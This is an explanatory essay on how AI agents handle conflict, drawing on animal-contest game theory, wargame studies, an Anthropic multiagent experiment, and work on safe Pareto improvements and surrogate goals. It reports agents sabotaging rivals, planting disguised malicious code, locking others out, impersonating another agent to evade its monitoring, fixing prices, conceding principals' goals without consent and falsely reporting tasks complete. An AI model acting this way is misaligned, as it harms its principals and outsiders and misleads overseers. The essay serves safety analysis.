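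In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) adapted this wargame to see whether an ordinary user could reduce the escalation. They used Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training, and scored each action from −2 for peace talks or disarmament to 60 for a nuclear strike. With the original instructions, the average score was 6.37 per country.

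Asking each agent to think privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted lowered the score by 57%, to 2.76. Asking it to balance its objectives against the risk of provoking others lowered the score by 28%, and giving it a summary of research on escalation, about 50 words long, lowered it by only 8%. Elbaum and Panter also reduced the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words, from 1 to nearly 0. This cut the score by 48%, which suggests that much of the original escalation came from the model randomly making unlikely choices.

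Nuclear strikes disappeared when the agents had to think about de-escalation, but they had already been rare, with roughly six strikes in ten runs of the whole game. Escalation still rose over the 14 days under every treatment. The experiment gave all eight countries the same instructions, so it doesn't show what happens when a restrained agent meets an aggressive one. In Payne's games without a deadline, opponents exploited GPT-5.2's restraint. A principal that makes its agent more peaceful may therefore need some way to keep it from becoming an easy target.

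Developers have since replaced all three of Payne's models, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of his game with newer ones. Later researchers have instead varied the setting. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all of Payne's games were in English and asks whether other languages carry associations that would strengthen restraint. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends the scenarios to nuclear proliferation and arms control. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear powers, and they argue that the cause of escalation in such games is still unknown. It could be the models' training, the roles they receive or the rules for winning, and Payne's design changed too many of these at once to separate their effects.

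## Can AI agents agree on a harmless contest in place of a fight?

Some AI agents have proposed a harmless contest without any prompting, but only after sabotaging each other's work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes the experiment. Three copies of the same Claude model each had their own virtual machine (a simulated computer) and an ordinary programming job, which was to translate a Python program on a fourth, shared machine into another language. One copy was told to use Rust, another Go and the third TypeScript. At first, none of them knew the others existed. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs for each model it tested.

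All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, shut down each other's programs and planted malicious code that seemed to come from a rival. Anthropic sorted the endings into four types:

- Force: one agent locked the others out of the shared machine.
- Passivity: all but one of the agents refused to continue.
- Truce: all the agents agreed to stop, or agreed on some other way to settle the matter.
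- No settlement: the conflict was still going on when the run ended.

With Mythos 5, the most capable model in the experiment, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. *When Agents Fight* (2026), a commentary by the software vendor Hyrax, reports that 61% of Sonnet 4.6 runs and 60% of Opus 4.6 runs ended by force, though Anthropic's text does not give these figures.

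Anthropic counted some runs as truces even though one agent had first locked the others out. In these runs, which involved Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, the agent later restored the others' access and then agreed to a truce with them. Anthropic does not say how many such runs there were. It notes that the Mythos models often locked out their rivals before resolving the conflict, and warns that more capable models can use force more quickly.

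### Sabotage without warning

Anthropic reports no threat, warning or show of strength before the sabotage. It published only excerpts from the runs, so a few may have contained one, but the behaviour it describes is closer to the opposite of a threat display, which works only if the rival notices it and knows who is giving it. These agents hid their programs and disguised their code. In one excerpt, Mythos Preview considered revoking its rivals' access and worried that this would be "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but these thoughts were private and so could not have deterred anyone.

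Unlike the stags on Rum, the agents attacked before communicating, though they could have sent a warning. They had no dedicated message channel, but when they made peace they left notes for each other in files and in the descriptions of their code changes. They apologised, removed their malicious code, explained that their instructions conflicted, and asked for a human to intervene.

The weapon may explain this. An agent without access can't retaliate, so a lockout resembles the weapons that favoured a first strike in Maynard Smith and Price's model. A warning would have given the rival time to strike first. The agents also had little to learn from a display of strength, since they were copies of one model and so equally capable.

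It isn't clear why the truces held. An agent that had been locked out once might have kept to a truce for fear of it happening again. Anthropic instead says the truces held because the agents realised that their rivals were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. It says that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider what the others were trying to do. To separate the two explanations, researchers could check whether agents that had been locked out made more concessions than agents that had not.

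Agents that are copies of one model won't necessarily keep the peace either. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents that could talk to each other played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time.

### A race between programs

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to a tournament. They measured how well the program performed in each language, and the losers let the winner take over the shared code. In the run that Anthropic describes, the agent working in Rust proposed that all sides accept "an objective, verifiable criterion". In its private reasoning, the agent predicted that Rust would probably win and called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also reminded itself not to appear to be looking for a measure that favoured Rust. Rust won, and the other two agents conceded.

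The tournament was more like the arbitrary rules that settle some contests between equals, such as letting the earlier arrival win, than like a shoving match between stags. A stag that loses a shoving match would probably lose a more dangerous fight too, but the speed of a Rust program doesn't help predict which agent could lock the others out.

Such a rule holds only if breaking it risks a damaging fight. The agents had reason to expect one after hours of sabotage. Anthropic calls the tournament a "commitment device" but doesn't describe anything that would have stopped a loser from resuming the conflict.

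Unlike stags, the agents also had to choose what to measure. The Go agent could have proposed measuring how quickly the program compiles, and the TypeScript agent could have proposed counting the programmers able to maintain it. If each had insisted on the test it expected to win, they would have ended up arguing about the test instead of the language. Speed at least had some value to the program's users, whereas a war of attrition only wastes time and energy.

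### The principals' losses

An animal that retreats gives up its own prize, but the losing agents in the tournament gave up something that belonged to their principals, who had asked for Go and TypeScript and had not agreed to let a speed test decide. One principal might have chosen Go because all its programmers knew the language. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a commentary from August 2026, argues that rules the agents can't rewrite should determine who may change a goal, who may stop the work and who decides whether it is complete.

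The shared machine could not follow all three instructions, so at least two principals would be disappointed. The problem was that the agents decided which ones. In truces where the agents stopped and asked for a human, the principals kept that decision. If agents concede too readily, principals may order them never to concede, which would bring back the fights.

Agents can also settle a conflict at the expense of people outside it. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When given a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Such an agreement would have spared their principals a price war by making customers pay more.

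The experiment can't show how often such conflicts happen in practice. Anthropic says behaviour in real deployments inspired the experiment, but the researchers created the conflict deliberately, and the agents had enough control of the shared machine to lock each other out. All the agents were Claude models, and Anthropic does not report whether it had trained Mythos 5 to make peace.

### Making the clash harmless

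Three equally capable agents could have drawn lots. Each principal would have had a one-in-three chance of getting its way, about the same as in a fight, without any sabotage. But this works only if the parties agree about their chances. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives the example of a game of Chicken in which a driver gets 5 for going straight while the other swerves, and 1 for swerving while the other goes straight. A coin toss between these outcomes gives each driver an expected payoff of 3. If each driver is confident that the other will swerve, each expects 5 and refuses the coin toss.

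A Pareto improvement is a change that benefits at least one party and harms none. It is a safe Pareto improvement if this holds however the parties would have behaved without it, so they don't have to agree about who would have won. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each country delegates the decision to a representative, much as a principal delegates to an AI agent. A representative can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. Having an army and refraining is better than having no army, whatever the other side does, so both countries arm. If both then demand the desert, they go to war and each gets a payoff of −5.

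Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that the countries tell their representatives not to raise armies, but to treat a clash of demands as if it were still a war. For example, each country could fine its representative heavily if both representatives demanded the desert.

| Representatives' choices | Each country's payoff with armies | Payoff the representatives pursue without armies | Each country's real payoff without armies |
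|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −5 | −5 | 1 |
| One demands, the other refrains | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Both refrain | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The representatives face the same incentives as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of losing 5, and all other outcomes stay the same.

With armies, this is the Hawk-Dove game with a prize worth 2 and an injury costing 12. If the representatives behaved like the animals in that model, each would demand the desert one time in six, and war would break out in one case out of 36. Removing the war would raise each country's average payoff from 0.83 to 1. If the representatives were more belligerent and fought half the time, removing the war would raise each country's average payoff by 3. The countries don't need to know how belligerent their representatives are, because removing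 the war can't leave them worse off in either case.

The arrangement depends on the representatives' artificial fear of a clash. If they knew that a clash would be harmless and cared only about the real payoffs, they would always do better by demanding, and both countries would get 1. A country whose rival would otherwise have backed down would then get 1 instead of 2, so it would reject the arrangement.

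Oesterheld and Conitzer write the condition as

u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty,

where Γ is the original game, Γˢ is the replacement, Π is the outcome that the representatives reach, and u gives each principal's real payoff. To show that a replacement meets this condition, they assume that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the rival does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each country must also make its instructions conditional on the other's, for instance through programs that read each other. A country that disarmed alone would lose 5 to an armed rival.

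### Symbolic contests and simulated wars

Sauerberg and Oesterheld use a symbolic contest, which they call a token game. Each player secretly writes down a move, both reveal their moves at the same time, and a binding agreement determines what they then do in the real dispute. In their version of Chicken, the second player also has an option to concede completely. This gives the first player 8 and the second nothing, so the second would not normally choose it. But 8 is more than the players get in total from any other outcome, so both can benefit if the first player compensates the second. The agreement changes the payoffs as follows:

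| Moves | Original payoffs | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First goes straight, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second goes straight | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This leaves the players' incentives unchanged, so a player who would go straight in the real game should also go straight in the token game.

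This contest isn't harmless, because if both players go straight in the token game, the agreement commits them to a lottery between a real crash and both swerving. For the average payoff to be −2, the chance of a crash must be 5 in 12. Going straight has to remain dangerous because the players care about their real payoffs here and would otherwise be bolder than in the original game.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes a contest closer to the stags' trial of strength. Two agents would bargain exactly as they had planned, but if they failed to agree, they would simulate a war and accept its result instead of fighting. The stronger side would have less reason to refuse this than a test unrelated to fighting, because it would probably win the simulation. The group mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent.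 However, an accurate simulation would need information about both sides' weapons and weaknesses, which an agent may be unwilling to reveal.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls the general method renegotiation. Programs first make their usual demands. If these clash, the programs switch to an outcome that is better for both. Suppose one agent demands half of a resource, while another demands 80% and has committed to destroying everything if it doesn't get its way. Renegotiation would let them keep both demands but replace the destruction with an ordinary fight over the resource, which would leave something for the winner.

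### A harmless target for threats

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a principal gives its agent so that rivals will threaten that goal instead of something the principal values. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. The term comes from a 2017 post by Tobias Baumann, whose *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* compared the added goal to a honeypot, a decoy that attracts attackers.

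In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob instructs his AI agent to object to Alice burning $100 of her own money as strongly as it objects to the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success.

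Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $500, his agent refuses 70% of such demands, and Alice always carries out a threat that fails. Bob then loses $350 on average to the advertisements. With the surrogate goal, Alice still succeeds 30% of the time and spends $70 on average, but the failed threats no longer harm Bob. Unlike a commitment never to give in, the surrogate goal doesn't make Alice worse off, so she has no reason to resist it.

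Alice must believe that Bob's agent takes both threats equally seriously. If she suspects that it will ignore a threat to burn money, she will threaten to run the advertisements instead. Even if she believes that it takes both equally seriously, she has no positive reason to switch to threatening to burn money. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but this could backfire if Alice doesn't know about the surrogate goal.

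Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can respond to a threat to burn money as they would to an ordinary threat. With GPT-4's help, they wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as a threat to spend the money on pineapple pizzas. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones, so the researchers had to instruct them not to.

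Simply telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Training the model on examples worked best, and a three-step method came close. In that method, the model first decides whether a message threatens the surrogate goal. If so, it opens a separate conversation and rewrites the message there as an ordinary threat. It then responds to the rewritten threat in another new conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals, so it can't dismiss the threat as harmless.

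The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which an agent could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. The method changed the models' behaviour in these scenarios by about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the trained models.

The tests used models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which developers have since replaced. The models could only give in or refuse, and the threats came from a script. The experiment therefore shows that a model can respond to both kinds of threat in nearly the same way, but not that a rival would believe this and change its threat.

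### Why rivals might refuse

An agent that expects a failed negotiation to be harmless may demand more. This follows from the Hawk-Dove game, in which Hawks become more common as injuries become less severe. A rival should therefore accept a harmless contest only if it can check that the agent's demands are the same as they would have been without one. This requires verifying how the agent would have behaved in a situation that never arose, which is difficult with a neural network. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that the agent might also raise its demands in advance. If it asks everyone for 60% instead of 50% because it expects most rivals to accept the harmless contest, it will have more real conflicts with those that don't.

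Rivals may also want a harmless contest but insist on different ones. Several safe Pareto improvements may be available, and each side may prefer the one that benefits it most. They would then have to bargain over which to use, as the programming agents might have had to bargain over the test.

Oesterheld has raised a more basic objection to his own theory. A safe Pareto improvement is better for everyone than a particular default, such as letting the representatives play the original game. But an agent that can bind itself has other options, such as committing to demand everything before its rival can respond. A proof that the harmless contest is better than the default doesn't show that it is better than this commitment. Renegotiation is partly meant to address this objection, because it can improve on many starting strategies, including aggressive ones.

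Surrogate goals are also harder to use when the two sides know little about each other. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, considers a case where the threatener, Alice, knows better than her target, Bob, how much she would lose by carrying out each threat. Running hostile advertisements might damage her reputation, while burning her own money might only make her look foolish. If Bob misjudges the difference between these losses, he may choose a surrogate goal that Alice ignores, or one that leaves her with less to lose by threatening him than before.

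Developers could also rule out these methods by accident. For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes a rule that an AI system must never change its goals without human approval. The rule is sensible, but it would prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal in a crisis when no human could be reached, so the group suggests an exception for that case. The group is also developing tests of whether models make hasty commitments that would rule out a harmless contest later. It reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material.

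## Which features of machine interactions break the comparison?

### Who pays for an injury?

A stag suffers his own injuries, so the danger of a fight directly affects whether he starts one. An AI agent's operator may be able to restore it from a backup within minutes or run another copy. Injury then harms the agent's side less, so in the Hawk-Dove game the agent should fight more.

The numbers used earlier can illustrate this, although they are invented and don't describe real agents. The prize is still worth V = 40, and the stable share of Hawks is V/C. If backups reduce the cost of an injury, C, from 100 to 50, Hawks rise from 40% to 80% of the population, and escalated meetings rise from 16% to 64%. Each fight causes one injury, so the expected injury per meeting is

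(V/C)² × C = V²/C

as long as C is greater than V. The total therefore grows as each injury becomes less serious, and it peaks when C equals V. Below that point every meeting already escalates, so cheaper injuries can't cause more fights and the total falls.

Fights may also hurt people with no part in the dispute, for instance by crashing a service they use. In the table, the assumed harm to outsiders is 30 per fight.

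| Cost of an injury (C) | Meetings that escalate | Injury to agents per meeting | Harm to outsiders per meeting | Average payoff to each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 16 | 4.8 | 12 |
| 50 | 64% | 32 | 19.2 | 4 |
| 40 | 100% | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 20 | 100% | 20 | 30 | 10 |

Agents are worse off with moderately good backups than with none. Perfect backups would eliminate the agents' losses, but every meeting between agents would then harm outsiders.

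A backup may also restore the agent without restoring what its principal lost. Suppose an injury still destroys files worth 100 to the principal, but the agent acts as if the loss were 50. The agents then fight in 64% of meetings, and each principal loses 12 on average instead of gaining 12.

Agents can neglect their principals' losses even when they have no rival. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues had twenty AI researchers spend two weeks trying to break agents that had their own computers and email accounts. One researcher asked someone else's agent to keep a secret, and then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it planned to reset its email account. It did so after the researcher approved the plan twice, and lost access to its mail. The agent's owner bore the loss but had not approved the plan.

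Experience with drones suggests that losing a machine rather than a crew can also calm a conflict. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet with people on board, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested this difference in games where national security professionals responded to the loss of either an American drone or a crewed American aircraft. The games, along with survey experiments on military officers, supported the idea that states retaliate less for a lost drone. But states also send drones more readily. CNA's *Summary Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* warns that leaders may escalate deliberately more often when they put no personnel at risk. The Hawk-Dove game includes only the greater readiness to fight,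 because it treats each meeting as separate and leaves out later retaliation.

Designers can increase what agents lose by fighting without making the agents harder to restore. Suppose that C is 50 and that both agents forfeit a deposit of 25 whenever they fight. Each then averages −30 from a fight, as when C was 100, and the share of Hawks returns to 40%. The forfeited deposits could compensate outsiders. The deposit deters fighting only if the agents' decisions respond to it, which depends on the people who train and instruct them.

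### Agents with no later encounters

An agent that exists for a single job has no future to protect, like a male fig wasp stuck in its fig. Enquist and Leimar's condition allows fatal fighting between unrelated animals when the present contest is worth more than everything that could follow it. An agent meets this condition if it is competing for a job worth 40 and its operator will delete it afterwards. It would not meet the condition if it could expect ten later jobs worth 10 each and would lose all of them if injured.

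The agent's operator usually does have a future, though. The operator may want to send other agents to the same marketplace next week, and a reckless agent could hurt their prospects there. If penalties carry over to the operator's later agents, and the agent's training or instructions make it avoid those penalties, the operator's future can restrain the agent in place of its own. Hiding the end date would also help, since Chupilkin's agents always ended up attacking when they knew which period was last.

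Another option is to divide one large prize into many small ones. In the simulations in *The evolution of cooperative turn-taking in animal conflict*, some populations evolved to take turns when the resource was worth little. Winning made an individual less persistent in the next contest, so the two rivals alternated. Other populations with equally small prizes evolved ordinary contests with lasting winners and losers, so small prizes don't guarantee turn-taking. Turn-taking also requires the rivals to meet again, which an agent that does only one job won't do.

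### Attacks that prevent retaliation

Retaliation can't deter an attack that leaves the victim unable to hit back, such as the lockouts in Anthropic's experiment.

The same invented values show when a surprise attack becomes worthwhile. Suppose that two agents behave like Retaliators and average 20 each while both display. A surprise attack disables the rival with probability d, and otherwise starts an ordinary fight. With C at 100, the attacker averages

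40d − 30(1 − d),

which exceeds 20 if d is above 71%. With C at 50, the ordinary fight is less harmful, so the threshold falls to 56%. An agent that expected an attack would strike at even lower odds, because waiting would no longer be worth 20.

Backups therefore have two opposite effects. They make fights less damaging, but they may also let a victim recover in time to retaliate. If a backup halves C and reduces d from 80% to 20%, a surprise attack earns only 4, which removes the incentive to attack. If it reduces d only to 60%, the attack still earns 22.

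Nuclear strategists call a situation stable when neither side feels pressure to strike first. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the more confident a nuclear state is in its ability to strike back, the less likely it is to adopt AI in ways that allow escalation at machine speed. It also warns that AI could weaken this confidence by helping rivals track submarines and mobile missile launchers. An AI agent that searched for its rival's backups could weaken the rival's confidence in the same way.

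A shared system can remove much of the danger by letting only a neutral administrator revoke access. The administrator could also keep each agent's backup where the others can't reach it. Neither measure protects agents that attack each other across the open internet, where no administrator controls both sides.

### Bluffers that change their names

An animal keeps the same body after a bluff, so dominant sparrows could attack the birds that Rohwer had dyed to look like them. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that AI agents have no such physical identity, and that no legal entity stands behind them by default. Their operators can escape a bad reputation by copying them or switching the underlying model.

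A rival can attack a bluffer on the spot without knowing its identity, but identity matters when the punishment comes later or from someone else. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that builds a reputation by serving customers honestly, and can at any time steal what they have entrusted to it and start again. This agent cheats rather than bluffs, but a bluffer also takes a gain now and tries to escape the consequences.

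With their main numerical values, the agent earns 6% of the money it handles in each period, or can take 70% at once. Suppose that its reputation changes very slowly and that it values next period's income at 90% of this period's. Its fees from now on are then worth

0.06/(1 − 0.9) = 0.6,

or 60% of the money it handles. This is less than it could steal, so a better reputation, which brings in more money, makes stealing more tempting. If it values next period's income at 95%, the fees are worth 120%, and a better reputation makes it more careful.

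In this model, an agent that starts again under a new name loses its whole track record. Cheating was therefore generally worthwhile in fewer situations when the agent had to adopt a new identity than when it could keep the old one with a lower rating. This suggests that a newcomer, unlike an agent with a long record, has almost nothing to lose by bluffing, so rivals have good reason to discount its threats.

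Gatta and colleagues also considered a stake that the agent forfeits for misconduct. Larger stakes usually made cheating worthwhile in fewer situations. But they tied up money the agent could have used elsewhere, and an honest agent responded by offering lower-quality service. The best stake in the model is therefore the smallest one that still prevents cheating.

An operator can also fake a good reputation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that registers many identities and has them vouch for each other, so that a rival checking its record sees what looks like wide support. The proposed remedy is to tie every identity to a verified principal and ignore endorsements that come from the same principal.

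Impersonation causes a different problem, because the victim may retaliate against the wrong agent. In Anthropic's experiment, an Opus 4.6 agent working in Rust planned to make its program identify itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring software would leave it alone. Shapira and colleagues found that people could deceive their agents by posing as someone else, and warned against treating a displayed name as proof of authority. Their agents could also edit the files that held their own instructions and memory, so even an agent using its real name might not behave the same way from one week to the next.

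*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses ways to attach a principal's identity to an agent. A label in the metadata of the agent's messages is easy to strip out, and a hidden watermark may be removable too. A trusted intermediary could hold the information instead, and an insurer could accept responsibility for some of the agent's actions. These arrangements reduce privacy, so they won't suit every use. They may be most useful where an agent can make serious threats.

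### Copies with nothing to reveal

Displays of strength can settle animal contests because the contestants differ. In *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, Geoff Parker recalls watching male dung flies fight over females. One male was generally larger or already had the female, and the difference was usually obvious. Parker had already drafted a theory based on such differences when he read Maynard Smith and Price's article, which assumed the contestants were equal.

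Two agents that run on the same model, with the same tools and computing power, can be equally capable. They then can't learn from a trial of skill who would win, and their contests may drag on as those between evenly matched animals do.

Copies also tend to make the same choices. Anthropic had 30 agents start building a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents that couldn't coordinate flooded a system of limited capacity with job requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

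Such similarity undermines the restraint in the Hawk-Dove game, which assumes that opponents choose independently. With V at 40 and C at 100, two independent agents that each attack with a probability of 40% fight in 16% of meetings. If they always make the same choice, they fight in 40% of meetings and both display in the rest. Their average payoff falls from 12 to

0.4 × (−30) + 0.6 × 20 = 0.

If two agents knew they would make the same choice, both could do better by displaying and earn 20 each. Anthropic's experiments give little reason to rely on this, since copies in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma all betrayed each other at once.

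Genetically identical animals would have a reason to hold back that copies of a model can lack. The animals' relatedness, r, would be 1, and under Enquist and Leimar's condition fatal fighting could then never evolve, because each would lose as much by killing the other as by dying itself. Copies of a model have the same weights but may serve principals with opposite aims, in which case one copy's success does nothing for the other's principal.

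Equal agents can still settle a dispute by an arbitrary rule, such as order of arrival or a random draw, and their past results may also be enough. *A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation* describes models by van Doorn and colleagues in which all the animals are equally able. In one stable outcome, previous winners become more aggressive and previous losers less so, which produces a rank order from past results alone. In another, the loser of a fight takes the higher rank. Either convention could prevent further fights between two copies if both follow the same one and can recognise each other.

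### Less time to back down

A roaring contest can last an hour, which gives a stag time to leave. AI agents can exchange thousands of messages in that time, which might help them assess each other. Speed becomes dangerous when an agent can complete an attack before its rival has processed the warning or a person can intervene.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by the research organisation RAND that predates current language-model agents, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. To signal resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had. This limits a player's own ability to back down, and it makes accidents more likely.

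RAND also suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially signals of de-escalation. Both findings concern conflicts between states, where people receive at least some of the signals. The findings may not apply to two software agents that exchange messages in a fixed format, although the agents could still misread each other's intentions.

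Speed can also make people give up control in advance. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* says that leaders who fear losing a war too quickly to respond might delegate the decision to launch nuclear weapons, or plan to launch on warning alone. It adds that leaders usually want to keep control of escalation, so they have a reason to resist such plans.

A mandatory delay could give agents some of the time a stag has before a fight. For example, a shared machine could wait ten minutes before carrying out any request to revoke another agent's access, and notify the target immediately. The target could then object, withdraw its claim or call a person. The delay has to apply to harmful actions rather than messages, because slowing messages would only make the dispute harder to settle.

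### When a contest has more than two sides

Most theories of animal contests assume two opponents, but others can join in. About 10% of contests between fallow bucks end when a third male disrupts them, according to research cited in *Cybernetic combatants support the importance of duels* (Fea, Boisseau and colleagues, 2020). To find out whether strength matters as much in a crowd as in a duel, Fea and colleagues used the computer-controlled players in StarCraft II, a war game in which each side gathers resources, builds forces and tries to destroy the others.

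In 720 battles, one player of varying strength faced between one and six opponents, with every player fighting for itself. A stronger player either had units that could absorb 20% more damage or played at a higher skill setting. It had a large advantage in duels, but this advantage shrank as more players joined. With more than four players, the stronger player won less often than chance would predict. Weaker players seemed to be at less of a disadvantage in larger battles, but this trend was not statistically significant.

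The advantage also shrank in 540 more battles where players started with ready-made forces, so the result did not depend only on how they gathered resources. Fea and colleagues suggest that a dominant player may acquire more territory than it can manage, or exhaust itself by attacking too much.

These players did not use threat displays, and nearly every battle continued until only one survived, so the study doesn't show how agents respond to signals. But if strength predicts victory less well when many agents fight, an honest display of strength gives each rival less reason to withdraw. However, a fight between two agents may leave both weak against a third, which gives them another reason to avoid fighting.

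An AI agent can't be sure how many rivals it faces, because software is easy to copy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that developers can spread the cost of training a model across millions of copies. An agent may defeat a rival in a fair contest and then face a thousand copies of it. The rival's principal would have to prove how many copies it could afford to run, and one agent's display can't show that. A platform could limit each principal to one agent in a dispute, or have agents settle their claims in pairs, but it would first need to know which agents belong to which principal.

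### Selection and training

Natural selection shaped threat displays and the responses to them together. An animal that ignored reliable threats risked injury, and one that fled from every bluff lost food or mates. Language models, by contrast, first learn to predict human text, and developers then adjust them by rewarding certain outputs. Anthropic observes that models have absorbed the content of human history without necessarily acquiring the dispositions it produced in people. A model can explain why a threat should be credible and still not act on that knowledge when a rival makes one.

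The text that models learn from may also mislead them. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that published writing on nuclear strategy contains a great deal about threats and resolve but little about how to calm a crisis or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because they want rivals to believe them, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on the public statements would be exposed to the threat displays but to little of the hesitation behind them.

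League and Dawson's results suggest a competing explanation, that the AI players' goals mattered more than the training text. The players in their border dispute found ways out of the crisis even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when that side was also given an explicit goal of resolving the dispute on its own terms. However, League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They propose running one model through one scenario several hundred times while varying the goals and whether players choose from a menu or write their own moves.

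Models can fail in a way that stags can't, by repeating a story they remember instead of responding to a rival. In one set of simulations of the Napoleonic Wars, the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game. A rival can't deter an agent that does this, because the agent's next move doesn't depend on what the rival does.

Training could partly substitute for natural selection if developers had agents face many different rivals and penalized them for injuries. Anthropic calls for training environments with social pressures like those that shaped people. Developers would need to choose rewards carefully, because rewarding only winning might train agents to bluff.

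### Advantages that animals lack

Machines also have ways to prevent conflict that animals don't. A computer can record every message and action in a dispute, so a bluff or a broken promise can leave evidence that others can check. But the record has to be one the agents can't write or change themselves. Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which an agent reported finishing a task when the state of its computer showed otherwise. Agents can also bind themselves through short programs that both sides can read.

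The largest advantage of machine interactions may be outside enforcement. In the Hawk-Dove game, Hawks persist because a lone Hawk among Doves gets 40 from every meeting while the Doves average 20. If an authority fines an agent more than 20 for every attack, even when its rival retreats at once, a lone Hawk does worse than the Doves and attacks disappear. If the authority detects only half the attacks, the fine has to exceed 40. The agents do not need to retaliate or display strength.

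Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain in which a client deposits payment for a job and an evaluator decides whether the agent receives it. A similar arrangement could require agents to make deposits that they would forfeit for sabotage. But the agents' principals would have to trust the evaluator, and the arrangement could not penalise an agent that had deposited nothing. An attacker with an unknown principal, outside the reach of any court or platform, could ignore any fine, and its rivals would again depend on their own ability to deter it.
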